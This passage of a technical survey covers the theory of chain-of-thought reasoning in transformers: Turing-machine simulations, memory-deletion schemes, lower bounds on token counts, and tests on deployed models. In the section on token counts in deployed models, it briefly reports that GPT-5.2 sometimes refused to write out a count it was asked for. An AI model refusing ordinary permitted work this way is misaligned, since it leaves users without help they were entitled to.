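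### From an automaton to a Turing machine

A Turing machine is a finite automaton with rewritable memory. Its memory consists of tapes, which are rows of cells that each hold one symbol, and it has a head over one cell of each tape. At every step, it reads the symbols under its heads, and a fixed table determines which state it enters, what it writes and which way each head moves. Any ordinary algorithm can run on a Turing machine.

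A tape may hold far more than one token can, and the network cannot alter a token after writing it. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore use each token to record only a change: the state entered, the symbols written and the head movements. The number of possible changes is fixed for a given machine, so the vocabulary does not have to grow with the input. For example, a machine with ten states, three tape symbols and three tapes, one of them a read-only input tape, has 10 · 3² · 3³ = 2,430 possible changes.

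Suppose the machine has taken four steps, with these effects on one tape:

| Token | Cell under the head | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | a | right |
| 2 | 1 | b | left |
| 3 | 0 | c | right |
| 4 | 1 | d | left |

To take the fifth step, the network needs the symbol now under the machine's head. One attention head finds the machine's position by averaging its past moves, with right as +1 and left as −1. The moves cancel, so the machine is at cell 0. Another attention head looks for earlier steps at which the machine was at cell 0. Tokens 1 and 3 match, and token 3 is later, so the cell contains c. If nothing matched, the cell would be blank. The feed-forward network then looks up the state and the symbols in the machine's table to get the next token.

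Averaging gives the head's position as a fraction whose denominator changes from token to token. Cell 5 might appear as 5/20 at one token and 5/31 at another. The hash φ removes this difference because it divides a vector by its length, which cancels any common factor, so φ(x/i, 1/i) = φ(x, 1). The network can therefore match equal positions without representing the number 5 itself.

Repeated visits cause another difficulty. Tokens 1 and 3 both match perfectly, so a head that averages over its top-scoring positions would mix a with c. The construction subtracts a small penalty from each score, and the penalty shrinks at later positions, so the latest match wins. The penalty must also stay below the gap between a match and a near miss. From position 5 on, Merrill and Sabharwal base it on

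f(i) = 6 / (100 · i(i−1)(i−2)(i−3))

which is always less than 1/(2i⁴). Attention can supply it because it comes from repeated subtraction. For example, 1/(i−1) − 1/i = 1/(i(i−1)), and two more rounds give the product of four terms.

The text lists changes to the tape, not the current tape itself. The network reconstructs each cell it needs from these changes, and the token that holds a cell's current contents may be thousands of steps old. Once the machine halts, the network reconstructs the output tape the same way and writes out its symbols.

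The simulation uses one token per machine step, and the theorems about how many tokens a problem needs rely on this ratio. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that proofs in this area typically work the same way, storing the machine's state and tape contents in the generated tokens. An earlier proof by Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic required the position codes to contain i, 1/i and 1/i². Merrill and Sabharwal object that layer normalisation prevents a transformer from representing a number like i that grows without limit, so they use fractions.

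### Where the proofs depart from real models

Four assumptions about the network separate these constructions from the models that people use:

| Assumption | Meaning | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging hard attention | A head weights its top-scoring positions equally and ignores the rest | Softmax gives every readable position some weight |
| Strict causal masking | A position reads only earlier positions | A position also reads itself |
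| Projected pre-norm | A layer may normalise a selected part of the vector | A layer normalises the whole vector |
| Logarithmic precision | The number of bits grows with the logarithm of the total length | 16 or 32 bits |

Of these, hard attention and precision matter most. Softmax can imitate hard attention if the scores are far enough apart, but the hash puts them very close together. To reduce a neighbour's weight to 1% of the match's weight at position 1,000, the network would have to multiply its scores by about nine trillion. Any fixed multiplier works only up to some length.

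The other two, strict masking and projected pre-norm, are milder. Only the Turing machine needs strict masking. The current position always matches its own query and is the latest match, so a head that could read it would never attend to earlier positions. Projected pre-norm lets the network normalise the four numbers of the hash without the rest of the vector. Merrill and Sabharwal credit David Chiang with noticing that an earlier version of their definition did not match standard transformers, and suggest that developers might try the generalised form in practice.

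The proofs concern expressive power only, so they give no reason to expect that trained networks use a layer-norm hash.

### State over Tokens

The constructions give each token an exact role because someone designed it. Levy and colleagues propose a description, which they call State over Tokens, for models that nobody designed in this way. Let S_0 be the user's input and M the function that one run of the model computes. Then

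S_(k+1) = S_k ⊕ M(S_k)

where ⊕ means appending. This is the same loop that Merrill and Sabharwal define, and the new part is the interpretation. Levy and colleagues treat each S_k as the state of a computation and ascribe to it the properties that states have in computer science.

A state contains only what the next steps need. In the parity run, "odd" leaves out the count m, the hash scores and the symbol fetched, which the network recomputes at every step. The Catalan function that writes only every other number leaves out even more, and it needs three calls instead of six if one call can handle two numbers.

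A state can also be written in a private code. For example, the Catalan function adds 10 to every number, so it writes 52 as its last value and removes the 10 only when it reports the answer, 42. The names of the states also make no difference in the automaton construction, because the network translates each token into a vector before using it.

How far trained models use private codes is an empirical question. Levy and colleagues suggest that training on human text may favour ordinary meanings, because an elaborate code would take extra computation and would not resemble the training data.

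They also describe a state as forward-looking, meaning that later steps use it but it does not determine the steps that produced it. For example, the token "odd" after three bits could have come from 100, 010, 001 or 111. They contrast this with a log, which records past cycles. The Turing machine construction does not fit this contrast well. Its tokens are a log from which anyone who knows the machine can replay every step, and they also serve as the state because the network cannot overwrite its memory. So a chain of thought can be both a state and a faithful record, although nothing in the loop guarantees this.

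The framework's weakness is that it defines the state, S_k, as the whole text so far. This definition holds because the whole text is always enough to continue from, but it doesn't show which tokens matter or what they encode.

Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026), in *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, offer a stricter definition, which ties the text to a particular process. The process has a set of states, a set of operations, a transition rule that maps a state and an operation to the next state, and a read-out function that turns the final state into an answer. A run leaves a trace of triples (s_k, a_k, s_(k+1)), each consisting of a state, an operation and the resulting state. An ideal chain of thought is this trace written out as text. For 1011, with each bit as an operation, the trace is

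(even, 1, odd), (odd, 0, odd), (odd, 1, even), (even, 1, odd)

and the read-out turns "odd" into 1. Lumbantobing and Situngkir add a graph with an arrow from each result to every later result that uses it directly. For parity, the states form a simple chain. For the Catalan numbers, every number has an arrow to all the later ones. Because the arrows correspond to stretches of text, researchers can block attention along one of them and check whether the model's predictions get worse.

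Their definition also requires the chain to carry information about the answer, measured as the drop in the model's uncertainty about the answer once it has the chain. Taken literally, this measure is zero for a model that always writes the correct chain and answer, because its answer was never uncertain. The measure makes more sense if it compares the model's uncertainty given the chain with the same model's uncertainty when it answers directly.

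Lumbantobing and Situngkir trained an 86-million-parameter network on such written-out runs, using an Indonesian method for teaching left-to-right arithmetic. The network first learned the procedure. Later in training, it also began to retrieve intermediate results without working through the steps the text described. The trace may therefore not match the computation, even in a network trained only on traces of a known process.

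### Cached activations

Later positions can read the cached keys and values of earlier positions as well as their tokens, although Levy and colleagues call the tokens the "sole carrier" of information between cycles. *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) divides a running model into seven stores, including one for the token history and another for the activations and the cache. Each forward pass can draw on both of these stores, so a result that the network computes at one position and never writes down can still reach later positions. For example, a network writing parities might use its middle layers to count the 1s and write only "even", and higher layers at later positions could still read the count.

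This adds no information, because the model could rebuild the cache, including the unwritten count, from the tokens alone. In a shorter version of their paper, Levy and colleagues adjust the whiteboard analogy accordingly, so that before each interval the person rereads the board from the start and repeats the thinking that led to each word.

The claim is correct about the information but wrong about how it travels, because the written word is only one of the paths a result can take. This complicates experiments that edit tokens. If a researcher changes a written "even" to "odd", the activations at the position that produced "even" stay the same, and later positions can still read them. If the model continues as though the word were still "even", it may have recovered the original value from those activations.

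The cache cannot replace written tokens in a long computation, because only a written token returns a result to the first layer. A 30-layer network that kept a running parity entirely in its activations, with one update per layer, could make at most 30 updates.

Cached activations also stay fixed once the model has processed a position, whatever it writes later. *Trace as State* (Zou and Tang, 2026) shows how much this can increase the storage needed in an idealised case. A processor reads a sequence c_1, ..., c_n once and updates a state by s_i = U(s_(i−1), c_i), with the starting state given as part of the problem. If the starting state comes before the sequence, the processor only has to store the current state, which takes b bits. If it comes after, the processor must prepare for every possible starting state. In the worst case, it has to store a complete table from starting states to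 final states, which takes b·2^b bits, or 10,240 bits for a 10-bit state.

A transformer keeps its activations for the whole text, so the theorem does not apply to it directly, and Zou and Tang use it only as motivation. Their experiment asks whether a model's reasoning is more useful if the model has it before rereading the material. They ran each model five times on a long problem, collected the reasoning, and gave it back in a fresh pass, either before the long text or after it. In both cases the question itself came at the end. One task was to find all the predecessors of a point in a network described by a long list of links. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers:

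| Model | First pass | Reasoning after the text | Reasoning before the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 29.2 | 43.0 | 81.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.4 | 83.2 | 100.0 |

Placing the reasoning before the question gave a better score than placing it after in 26 of 27 comparisons across three models and three benchmarks. The wording was the same in both positions, so the advantage must come from the position. In ordinary generation, the chain of thought always comes after the question, so it can guide what the model looks up but cannot improve how the model processed the question.

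### Append-only and erasable memory

A Turing machine that counts to a million in binary needs about 20 cells, which it overwrites repeatedly. The simulation by Merrill and Sabharwal writes a new token for every step, so it produces more than a million tokens. The central limitation of chain of thought, according to *PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025), is that intermediate work stays in the context after it is no longer useful.

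Their remedy is a deletion rule modelled on function calls in programming. The network writes a marker that opens a call, then its working, a separator, the result, and a marker that closes the call. When the closing marker appears, the system deletes the working and all three markers, leaving the earlier context followed by the result. Calls can contain other calls. The network has to learn where to put the markers, but the deletion is a fixed rule outside the network.

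The rule is only safe if the remaining text is enough to continue from, and Yang and colleagues define this precisely. Let π be the function that chooses the next token, and let s be a function that shortens texts. They call s a state function if, for all texts x, x′ and y,

π(s(x)) = π(x)

s(x) = s(x′) implies s(xy) = s(x′y)

s(s(x)) = s(x)

The shortened text must lead to the same next token, and two texts with the same state must remain interchangeable whatever is added to both. Shortening a text a second time must also have no further effect. Leaving the text unchanged meets all three conditions, and Levy and colleagues describe the state as this full text. A good state function removes much of the text. For a suitably designed parity network, the state after reading three bits of 1011 would be the current parity and the one unread bit. For a Turing machine, it is the machine's current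 state, the contents of the tape and the position of the head.

Yang and colleagues prove that with such deletions, a fixed transformer can simulate any Turing machine that takes T steps and uses S cells. The number of tokens it writes is proportional to T, but its context never grows beyond a length proportional to S. The number of tokens depends on how often the network summarizes its state. In a run of 10,000 steps with a state of 100 tokens, writing out the state after every step would add a million tokens. If the network instead waits until the context is twice as long as the state, it writes 100 summaries of 100 tokens each, which doubles the total to 20,000 tokens, and the context never exceeds about 300. This proof also uses averaging hard attention, and its position code is the position number itself, the kind of unbounded quantity that Merrill and Sabharwal took care to avoid.

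Yang and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on traces of correct algorithms, with the markers already in place. The context window was 2,048 tokens. One task was to decide whether a logical formula can be satisfied. With ten variables, deletion cut the longest text from 13,804 tokens to 2,507. The network with deletion answered all 100 test problems correctly, while the same network with an ordinary chain got 50%, no better than guessing. On a logic puzzle with five houses and five kinds of attributes, the network scored 97% with deletion and 25% with an ordinary chain. The ordinary chains did not fit in the window, so these results mainly reflect the effect of running out of space. In a separate test on smaller problems with no limit on the window, both methods could learn the task, but deletion required less training computation.

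Several later papers vary the scheme. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) brings the theory closer to real networks by analyzing softmax attention and low precision. Its model periodically writes a summary and continues from the summary alone, so the summary must also preserve whatever the model still needs from the question. InftyThink, a practical method, is almost the same but keeps the question in the context throughout. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), the model stores unfinished contexts on a stack and restores each one when the call it depends on returns. *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026) combines PENCIL's deletion rule with a memory outside the context.

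In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained existing reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to summarise their own reasoning block by block. To make the training data, they split 228,000 reasoning traces into blocks and had a language model summarise each one. Whenever a trained model finishes a summary, the system removes the block it covers from the cache. In the training data, an average block has about 1,150 tokens and its summary about 194.

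A second language model judged whether each of those summaries could replace its block. Only 28% passed at the first attempt, but 92% passed after feedback. In one example, a block set up a calculation of the chances in a basketball series. The first summary described the approach but left out the recurrence formula and the starting value, so a model could not have continued the calculation from it.

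With good summaries, most of the text was unnecessary. On the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% with deletion, compared with 75.2% for the original model. An 8-billion-parameter model lost more, falling to 57.3%. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 64.9%, about the same as a control model that had equal extra training but never deleted anything.

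These models also allow a harder test of the claim that written tokens are the sole carrier of the state. The system deletes a block but keeps the cached activations of its summary, which the network computed while it could still read the block, so the remaining text no longer determines the cache. Kontonis and colleagues compared normal operation with a version that discarded the cache after each summary and rebuilt it from the question and the summaries alone. The summaries were generated in the same way in both cases. Rebuilding the cache lowered accuracy on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME from 66.1% to 50.8%. Some of the loss may have occurred because the model had trained only with the original activations.

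A further experiment looked for the surviving information directly. Kontonis and colleagues inserted a random five-digit code into a block and trained a small network to read the digits from the activations of later summaries. The text of the summaries had nothing to do with the code, and guessing gives 10% per digit:

| Activations examined | Digits recovered, 8B model | Digits recovered, 32B model |
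|---|---|---|
| Summary of the block with the code | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| Next summary, written after the block was deleted | 26.7% | 23.0% |

A summary written before the code appeared gave exactly chance accuracy. In a small four-layer network trained on synthetic data, traces of the code persisted up to seven summaries later. The leak stayed constant throughout training, which suggests that it comes from the architecture rather than training. The digits show that deleted information remains readable in the activations, but not that the model uses it. The drop in accuracy is more relevant evidence of use.

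## How many tokens a computation needs

A transformer can imitate a Turing machine at a cost of one token per machine step, so the number of tokens it may write limits what it can compute. Theorists treat the number of decoding steps as a function t(n) of the input length n, and they write CoT(t(n)) for the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve in that many steps. With a fixed vocabulary and about log n bits of precision, the main results are:

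| Decoding steps | For n = 1,000 | Enough for | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to log n | about 10 | Nothing known beyond a single pass | TC0 |
| Proportional to n | about 1,000 | Any finite automaton, and anything a Turing machine does in linear time | Roughly quadratic time, and linear memory |
| Polynomial in n | 1,000,000 for n² | All of P | P |
| Unlimited | no limit | Anything a Turing machine can do | Turing machines |

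The third column mostly assumes averaging hard attention and the other idealisations of the simulation proofs. The upper limits hold without them.

### Three inclusions

Merrill and Sabharwal derive most of the table from three inclusions. TIME(t) is the set of problems a Turing machine can solve in a number of steps proportional to t, and SPACE(s) is the set it can solve using a number of memory cells proportional to s.

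TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t)

CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n)

CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²), ignoring logarithmic factors

The first holds because the transformer writes one token per machine step. For the second, a Turing machine keeps the t written tokens in memory and computes each new one in extra memory proportional to log n, which it then erases and reuses. For the third, the machine runs n + t forward passes, each of which reads at most n + t stored keys and values and does a little arithmetic on short numbers for each.

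If t is a polynomial, the first and third inclusions together imply that chains of polynomial length can solve exactly the problems in P. Some of these problems take far too many tokens in practice. For example, a Turing machine can search a network of one-way links for a path in about n² steps, so a chain with one token per step would need about a million tokens for an input of length 1,000.

Linear chains are enough for the shuffles of five objects. They are enough for every context-free language (the kind of nested structure found in programming languages) only if all of these languages can be parsed in roughly quadratic time. The fastest parsing method that Merrill and Sabharwal cite is slower and takes as long as multiplying two n-by-n matrices.

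For logarithmic chains, the second inclusion gives Merrill and Sabharwal's bound of SPACE(log n), which is the class L. This bound left open whether ten or so tokens might let a transformer solve the hardest problems in L. Kolaitis and Sengupta's August 2026 survey gives the smaller class TC0, following a 2024 result by Li and colleagues. With a constant number of bits of precision, the class shrinks further to AC0.

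The argument for the TC0 bound is short. If there are two possible tokens and the chain has log2 n of them, only n different chains are possible. A circuit can check every token of every chain in parallel, testing whether it is the one the transformer would write after the tokens before it. In exactly one chain, every token passes, and the circuit reads the answer from that chain. A larger fixed vocabulary gives more candidates, but the number is still polynomial in n. The argument fails for a chain of n tokens, because the circuit would have to test 2^n candidates, which is more than a polynomial-size circuit can hold.

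The last row of the table changed recently, when *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proved that softmax transformers with an unlimited chain of thought can run any algorithm. Earlier proofs relied on hard attention to find the position of a simulated Turing machine's head, and nobody knew how to do this with softmax. The new proof avoids the problem by simulating a counter machine, which has a fixed set of states and a few counters that it can raise, lower and compare with zero. A counter machine can run any algorithm that a Turing machine can. Softmax attention is good at counting, so it can recover the value of a counter from the tokens written so far.

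Without position information, this construction cannot even recognise palindromes. It handles arbitrary inputs once the attention scores include a term that depends on the relative positions of two tokens. Jiang and colleagues also prove a form of learnability. An idealised learner that favours simple networks is given the correct chains for all inputs up to some length. If that length is large enough, the learner finds a network that is correct on inputs of every length. This result goes further than the hard-attention proofs, although real training does not follow the idealised procedure.

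Counter machines are slow because each step changes a counter by no more than a fixed amount. A machine that stores 100 bits of tape as a single number may need about 2^100 steps to reach that number. The proof therefore shows what softmax transformers can do with unlimited tokens, but it does not extend the one-token-per-step result to them.

### Distracting every attention head

The third inclusion implies that if every Turing machine needs n⁶ steps to solve a problem, a transformer needs a chain of about n³ tokens. Such problems exist, but hardly anyone has proved that a natural problem in P needs more than linear time. The first inclusion creates a further obstacle, because a proof that a problem needs n² tokens would also prove that every Turing machine needs at least about n² steps to solve it. Amiri and colleagues give this as the reason their own bounds, the first systematic ones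 for specific problems, stay close to linear.

The lower bound assumes unique hard attention, in which each head reads only the highest-scoring position. Its other assumptions are loose, which makes the bound stronger. The numbers of layers and heads stay fixed, but the vectors may get wider as the input gets longer, the feed-forward part may compute any function, the vocabulary of the chain may be infinite, and there may be a separate network for every input length.

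A single attention head that reads only one position can compute the AND of any number of bits without a chain of thought. It gives zeros a higher score than ones, so it reads a 0 if there is one anywhere in the input. Because the whole input influences which position the head reads, a model with such heads doesn't always need many tokens to take in n bits.

This proof fixes some of the input bits in advance and leaves the rest free, as does the proof that parity is not in AC0. A head attends to whatever scores highest, so a fixed bit with a high enough score keeps the head's attention regardless of the free bits. Amiri and colleagues prove that fixing a small share of the input, say 1%, can draw enough attention away from the free bits that each internal vector depends on at most c input bits, where c does not grow with n.

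Suppose the network then writes m tokens. To produce each one, it uses H heads in each of L layers, and each head reads one vector that depends on at most c bits. Fixing about c·H·L more bits determines the token, and fixing c·H·L·m bits determines the entire chain, including the answer. If m grows more slowly than n, then for large enough n nearly all the bits are still free, but none of them can change the answer. This is impossible for parity, so the length of a chain that computes parity must grow at least linearly with n.

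The same argument covers several other problems. All entries are up to a constant factor:

| Problem | Tokens needed | Shortest chain constructed |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of n bits | n | n |
| Middle bit of the product of two n-bit numbers | n | n·log n |
| Median of n numbers | n | n |
| Path in a network with V points and E one-way links | E·log V | E·log V |

The short chain for multiplication uses the fast Fourier transform, while the schoolbook method takes about n² tokens. Naming a point takes log V bits, so the bound for paths is also linear in the length of the input.

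Amiri and colleagues derive the path bound by converting parity into a path-finding problem on a network. The network has two points for each stage of the string, "even so far" and "odd so far". A 0 links each point to the point of the same kind at the next stage, and a 1 links it to the other kind. For 1011, the path from the first "even" goes through odd, odd and even, and ends at odd. A general method for finding paths would therefore also compute parity. Since path-finding in these networks is in TC0, the bound does not depend on any unproved separation between complexity classes.

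If a finite automaton's problem is in AC0, the network needs no chain of thought to solve it. Otherwise, the chain's length must grow linearly with the input's length.

The constant in this linear lower bound may still be extremely small. In the proof, each layer turns a dependence on c bits into a dependence on c·(2^c·k·H + 1) bits, where H is the number of heads and k is a whole number that depends on how many bits must stay free. Even with H = 2 and k = 1, c grows from 1 to 5 after one layer, 325 after two, and more than 10^100 after three. The theorem rules out chains that grow more slowly than the input, but it gives no useful minimum chain length for a string of 1,000 bits.

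Experiments give a better idea of the constant. Amiri and colleagues trained ordinary softmax transformers on parity for strings of up to 500 bits and shortened the chain by keeping only every k-th running parity. Training succeeded up to about k = 3, so one token can cover about three bits. For medians of up to 99 numbers, the full chain always worked, but dropping every other number led to some failures. Shorter chains can therefore save a constant factor, but the factor is small if these results are typical.

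### How much information crosses a cut

Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, restrict a transformer's flow of information rather than requiring hard attention. They suspect that large models can carry only a small amount of exact information from one part of a text to another, and formalise this in a model called the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO).

Take an input x_1 ... x_n and cut it after any position k. Information from the part before the cut can reach the part after it in two ways. A function f summarises the first part in a bits without access to the second part, because a position in a language model cannot read later ones. An attention function g then picks out up to b individual tokens from the first part. It may use the whole second part to choose them, but it judges each token separately. Finally, a function h computes the answer from the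 summary, the set G of picked tokens and the second part:

h(f(x_1 ... x_k), G, x_(k+1) ... x_n, k) = the correct answer

This must hold for every cut. If g selects more than b tokens, it must also hold no matter which b of them h receives. A problem is easy in this model if fixed values of a and b are enough for all input lengths, and hard otherwise. The functions may be arbitrarily complicated.

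Parity is easy, with a = 1 and b = 0. If the cut divides 1011 into 10 and 11, the summary is the parity of 10, which is 1, and h combines it with the parity of 11, which is 0. Looking up the symbol at a given position is also easy, since one attended token is enough. Simulating any finite automaton is easy because the summary only has to contain its current state. Majority is hard because the summary has to contain how far ahead the ones or zeros are, which takes about log n bits.

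*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) extends the BAPO model to chains of thought. A BAPO with fixed a and b produces each token, which is then added to the input for the next step. This process can solve any problem that an algorithm can solve, so the question is how many tokens it takes.

Their lower bounds use the pigeonhole principle. Suppose the summary is a single bit, and three versions of the first part end in 111, 011 and 001 but are otherwise identical, with equally many zeros and ones in the identical portion. There are only two possible summaries, so two of the versions share one. If they are the versions ending in 111 and 011, let the second part be 001 for both. Outside the balanced portion, the first input then has four ones out of six bits and the second has three, so only the first has a majority of ones. The other pairs work the same way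 with a suitable second part.

The attended tokens could still reveal the difference between the two inputs, so the proof puts decoy tokens, which have the highest attention scores, in the portion that all versions share. The BAPO then receives the same summary, attended tokens and second part for both inputs, so it gives the same answer to both and gets one wrong.

With a chain of thought, the decoys have to draw attention at every step, because each new token can redirect it. Each step uses up only a limited number of decoys, so a chain that is short compared with the input leaves enough room there. The model then produces the same chain and the same answer for both inputs, so its answer is wrong for one of them.

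Tomlinson and colleagues prove linear lower bounds for three problems in this way:

| Problem | Tokens needed | Chain constructed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of n bits | n | n·log n |
| Triplet matching: do two of n numbers add up with the last one to a multiple of m? | n | n |
| Path in a network with n points and E one-way links | E | n² |

The chain for majority is longer than the bound by a factor of log n because it writes each running count in binary. Real vocabularies have single tokens for many numbers, which removes this factor at ordinary lengths. For paths, the two columns match when the network has about n² links.

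The constant again depends heavily on quantities that nobody has measured, in this case a and b. The proof for majority gives a minimum of about n/(4^(a+1)·b) tokens for n bits, which is one token per 16 bits if a and b are both 1, but one per 42 million bits if both are 10.

Some hard problems in this model can be solved with a chain that grows more slowly than the input. In pointer chasing, the input is a list of n numbers, each of which names a position in the list, and the task is to follow the pointers from position 1 for a given number of jumps. A single BAPO step cannot do this if the number of jumps grows with n, but a chain needs just one token per jump. For a list of 1,000 numbers and ten jumps, that is ten tokens, and most of the list is never used. The length of the chain depends on how many steps must be done in sequence.

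A loophole in the model also lets a chain of thought solve any yes-or-no problem in n + 1 tokens, including problems that no algorithm can solve, by copying the input and then answering. After the copy, the input appears twice in a row, so every cut leaves at least one complete copy on one side. Since f and h have unlimited computing power, whichever receives the complete copy can compute the answer, and at most one bit has to cross the cut.

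That makes upper bounds in the original model meaningless. Tomlinson and colleagues therefore introduce a stricter version, in which a machine with the same limits on a and b must also be able to compute the summary f. The constructions in the table meet this condition. The lower bounds still hold in the stricter version, because a limit on the more powerful model also applies to the weaker one.

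### Where the formal models disagree

These models give different answers about the same problems:

| Problem | Unique hard attention | BAPO | Circuit bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Linear chain | No chain | No chain required |
| Majority | Linear chain | Linear chain | No chain required |
| Shuffles of five objects | Linear chain | No chain | More than log n tokens, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Path through one-way links | Linear in the input | Linear in the number of links | More than log n tokens, if TC0 ≠ NL |

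The hard-attention entry for majority follows from the theorem for parity, because fixing a tenth of the bits can't decide the vote.

Each model limits a different resource. Unique hard attention can't average, so it can't count. A BAPO limits how much information can cross a split in the input, but allows unlimited computation on either side. Constant-depth circuits can move any amount of information, but only through a fixed number of stages.

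Majority shows the difference between the last two. A softmax head that averages over all the bits outputs the fraction of ones, and the feed-forward network only has to compare this with one half. A BAPO doesn't allow this head, because it combines n tokens and its output carries about log n bits. With 101 bits, the closest votes have 50 or 51 ones, and these two fractions differ by less than 0.01. Whether a large model can reliably preserve such a small difference is an empirical question, and Schnabel and colleagues in effect assume that it can't.

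The shuffles show the opposite gap. The problem is easy in the BAPO because seven bits are enough to record which of the 120 arrangements is current. It is also easy in the stricter version, where each summary can be computed from an earlier one, which amounts to updating a state from position to position through the text. A transformer with a fixed number of layers has no such recurrence. The BAPO therefore doesn't capture difficulty that comes from serial depth, which is the main reason for expecting chains of thought to help.

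A lower bound applies to a real transformer only if the transformer meets the proof's assumptions. Real transformers use softmax attention, so the hard-attention bound for parity need not hold for them. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) describes a construction by Kozachinskiy and colleagues in which a softmax transformer with a fixed number of layers computes parity without a chain of thought. The construction needs position encodings that grow with the position, and it omits layer normalisation.

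Amiri and colleagues accept that softmax can do more than hard attention. They chose high-sensitivity problems because softmax transformers also have trouble learning to solve these in a single pass. Their bound for parity is best read alongside that evidence. They leave open whether softmax permits a sublinear chain that is learnable in practice.

Results that call a problem "easy" need the same care, because they apply to a real transformer only if it has every ability the theoretical model assumes. Parity is easy for a BAPO, but GPT-5 failed at both parity and majority with reasoning turned off. The BAPO model predicts the failure on majority but not on parity, and the TC0 bound predicts neither.

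The number of tokens needed also depends on the size of the vocabulary. Merrill and Sabharwal keep it fixed, Amiri and colleagues allow it to be infinite, and Tomlinson and colleagues let it grow with the input alphabet. If a chain could use a separate token for every possible count, each token would carry log n bits instead of a constant number. Bounds that differ by a factor of log n may therefore describe the same procedure.

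### Token counts in deployed models

Tomlinson and colleagues tested their three problems on the December 2025 version of GPT-5.2 and on Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI and Google have since released more capable models, but no one seems to have published a repeat of the tests on them. The tests used inputs of size 5, 11, 25, 51, 75 and 101, with 250 "yes" and 250 "no" cases for each size. Each majority case had a margin of one vote, the smallest possible. For path-finding, the size was the number of points, and each network had at most three times as many links as points.

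With reasoning off, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell quickly to chance as the inputs grew. With reasoning on, its accuracy was nearly perfect on all three problems at every effort setting, and the number of reasoning tokens rose roughly in proportion to input size. Gemini 2.5 Pro used far more tokens, writing 8,000 to 9,000 each for majority and triplet matching at size 101, or more than 80 per item. Its accuracy on majority still dropped to about 75% on larger inputs.

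GPT-5.2's token use levelled off on two problems that are easy for a BAPO, finding the largest number in a list and checking whether two strings are equal, while its accuracy stayed near perfect. On a third easy problem, finding the last even number in a list, token use kept rising with size but stayed well below the level for the hard problems. Tomlinson and colleagues suggest that the model was making up for tracking position poorly, which a BAPO is assumed to do perfectly.

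A model may write more than it needs to, so its usual token count doesn't show how many tokens a problem requires. The researchers turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it to solve the problems in exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. With 50 or 100 words, the model recovered only part of the lost accuracy on triplet matching and path-finding. With 200 words, its accuracy was close to perfect even at size 101, so its internal reasoning had been much longer than necessary.

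These results are consistent with a linear requirement but can't establish one, because sizes up to 101 are small and a slowly growing requirement with a large constant could produce similar failures. The theorems also concern the worst case, while the path-finding cases were random, and many of the "yes" networks contained shortcuts that made the path easy to find. The tests do show that a budget of 50 words can be enough for small inputs and too little for larger ones of the same kind. A method that compresses reasoning to a fixed length could do well on a benchmark of short problems and fail on longer ones.

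GPT-5.2 failed differently on Majority, where it could carry out a short, reliable procedure but did not always use it. When the researchers told it to count the bits one at a time in its visible answer, it sometimes did so correctly. At other times it went straight to a total, which was often wrong, or refused to write out the count. Tomlinson and colleagues attribute the refusals to measures that keep the model from revealing its internal reasoning.

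Amiri and colleagues also found that chains grew at least linearly with input size in two earlier reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini. They tested parity for 10 to 70 bits, multiplication of numbers with 3 to 9 digits, and medians, and saw this growth on all three when they looked only at correct answers. For parity, DeepSeek-R1 copied out every bit and counted the ones. For multiplication, it used the quadratic schoolbook method, and its accuracy dropped sharply from ten digits on.

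*Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) measured the length of models' reasoning, in characters, on problems built around logical functions. Length grew linearly with problem size for every function, but was consistently greater for XOR (the parity of two bits) and its negation. Reasoning models stayed close to perfect throughout, while ordinary models that had to answer directly soon fell to chance or below as problems grew.

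The hard-attention bound predicts that chain length grows linearly with input length on parity, while a BAPO needs no chain to solve it. But a model that first copies out its input will show linear growth on almost any problem, so these curves are weak evidence for either account.

Nor does a long chain guarantee a correct answer. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compared four models on puzzles of increasing difficulty. From the easiest level to the hardest, average output rose from between 4,000 and 11,000 tokens to between 20,000 and 61,000, while accuracy collapsed:

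| Model | Easiest puzzles | Hardest puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.8% | 5.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 77.1% | 0.95% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 69.5% | 0% |

Kimi K2 wrote the most tokens at every level, while GPT-5 was the most accurate and used the fewest. The lower bounds apply to the shortest chain that can solve a problem. A model that has not found a good procedure can write far more tokens than that minimum and still fail to solve it.

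## Breaking a problem into subproblems

A chain of thought helps only if each token does a piece of work that one forward pass can manage and that later tokens can use. Finding the largest path sum in a grid is a simple example. The grid has 1 and 3 in its top row and 2 and 5 in its bottom row. A path runs from the top left corner to the bottom right, moving only right or down. A model can solve this by writing the best sum for reaching each cell:

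| Cell | Calculation | Value written |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 1 |
| Top right | 1 + 3 | 4 |
| Bottom left | 1 + 2 | 3 |
| Bottom right | 5 + the larger of 4 and 3 | 9 |

These values form a dependency graph like those of Lumbantobing and Situngkir, with arrows from 1 to 4 and 3, and from both 4 and 3 to 9. Since the arrows never form a loop, a model can write each value after all the values it depends on. Computer scientists call such an order a topological order. Here, both 1, 4, 3, 9 and 1, 3, 4, 9 are topological orders. A model that wrote 9 first would have to do all the computation in one pass.

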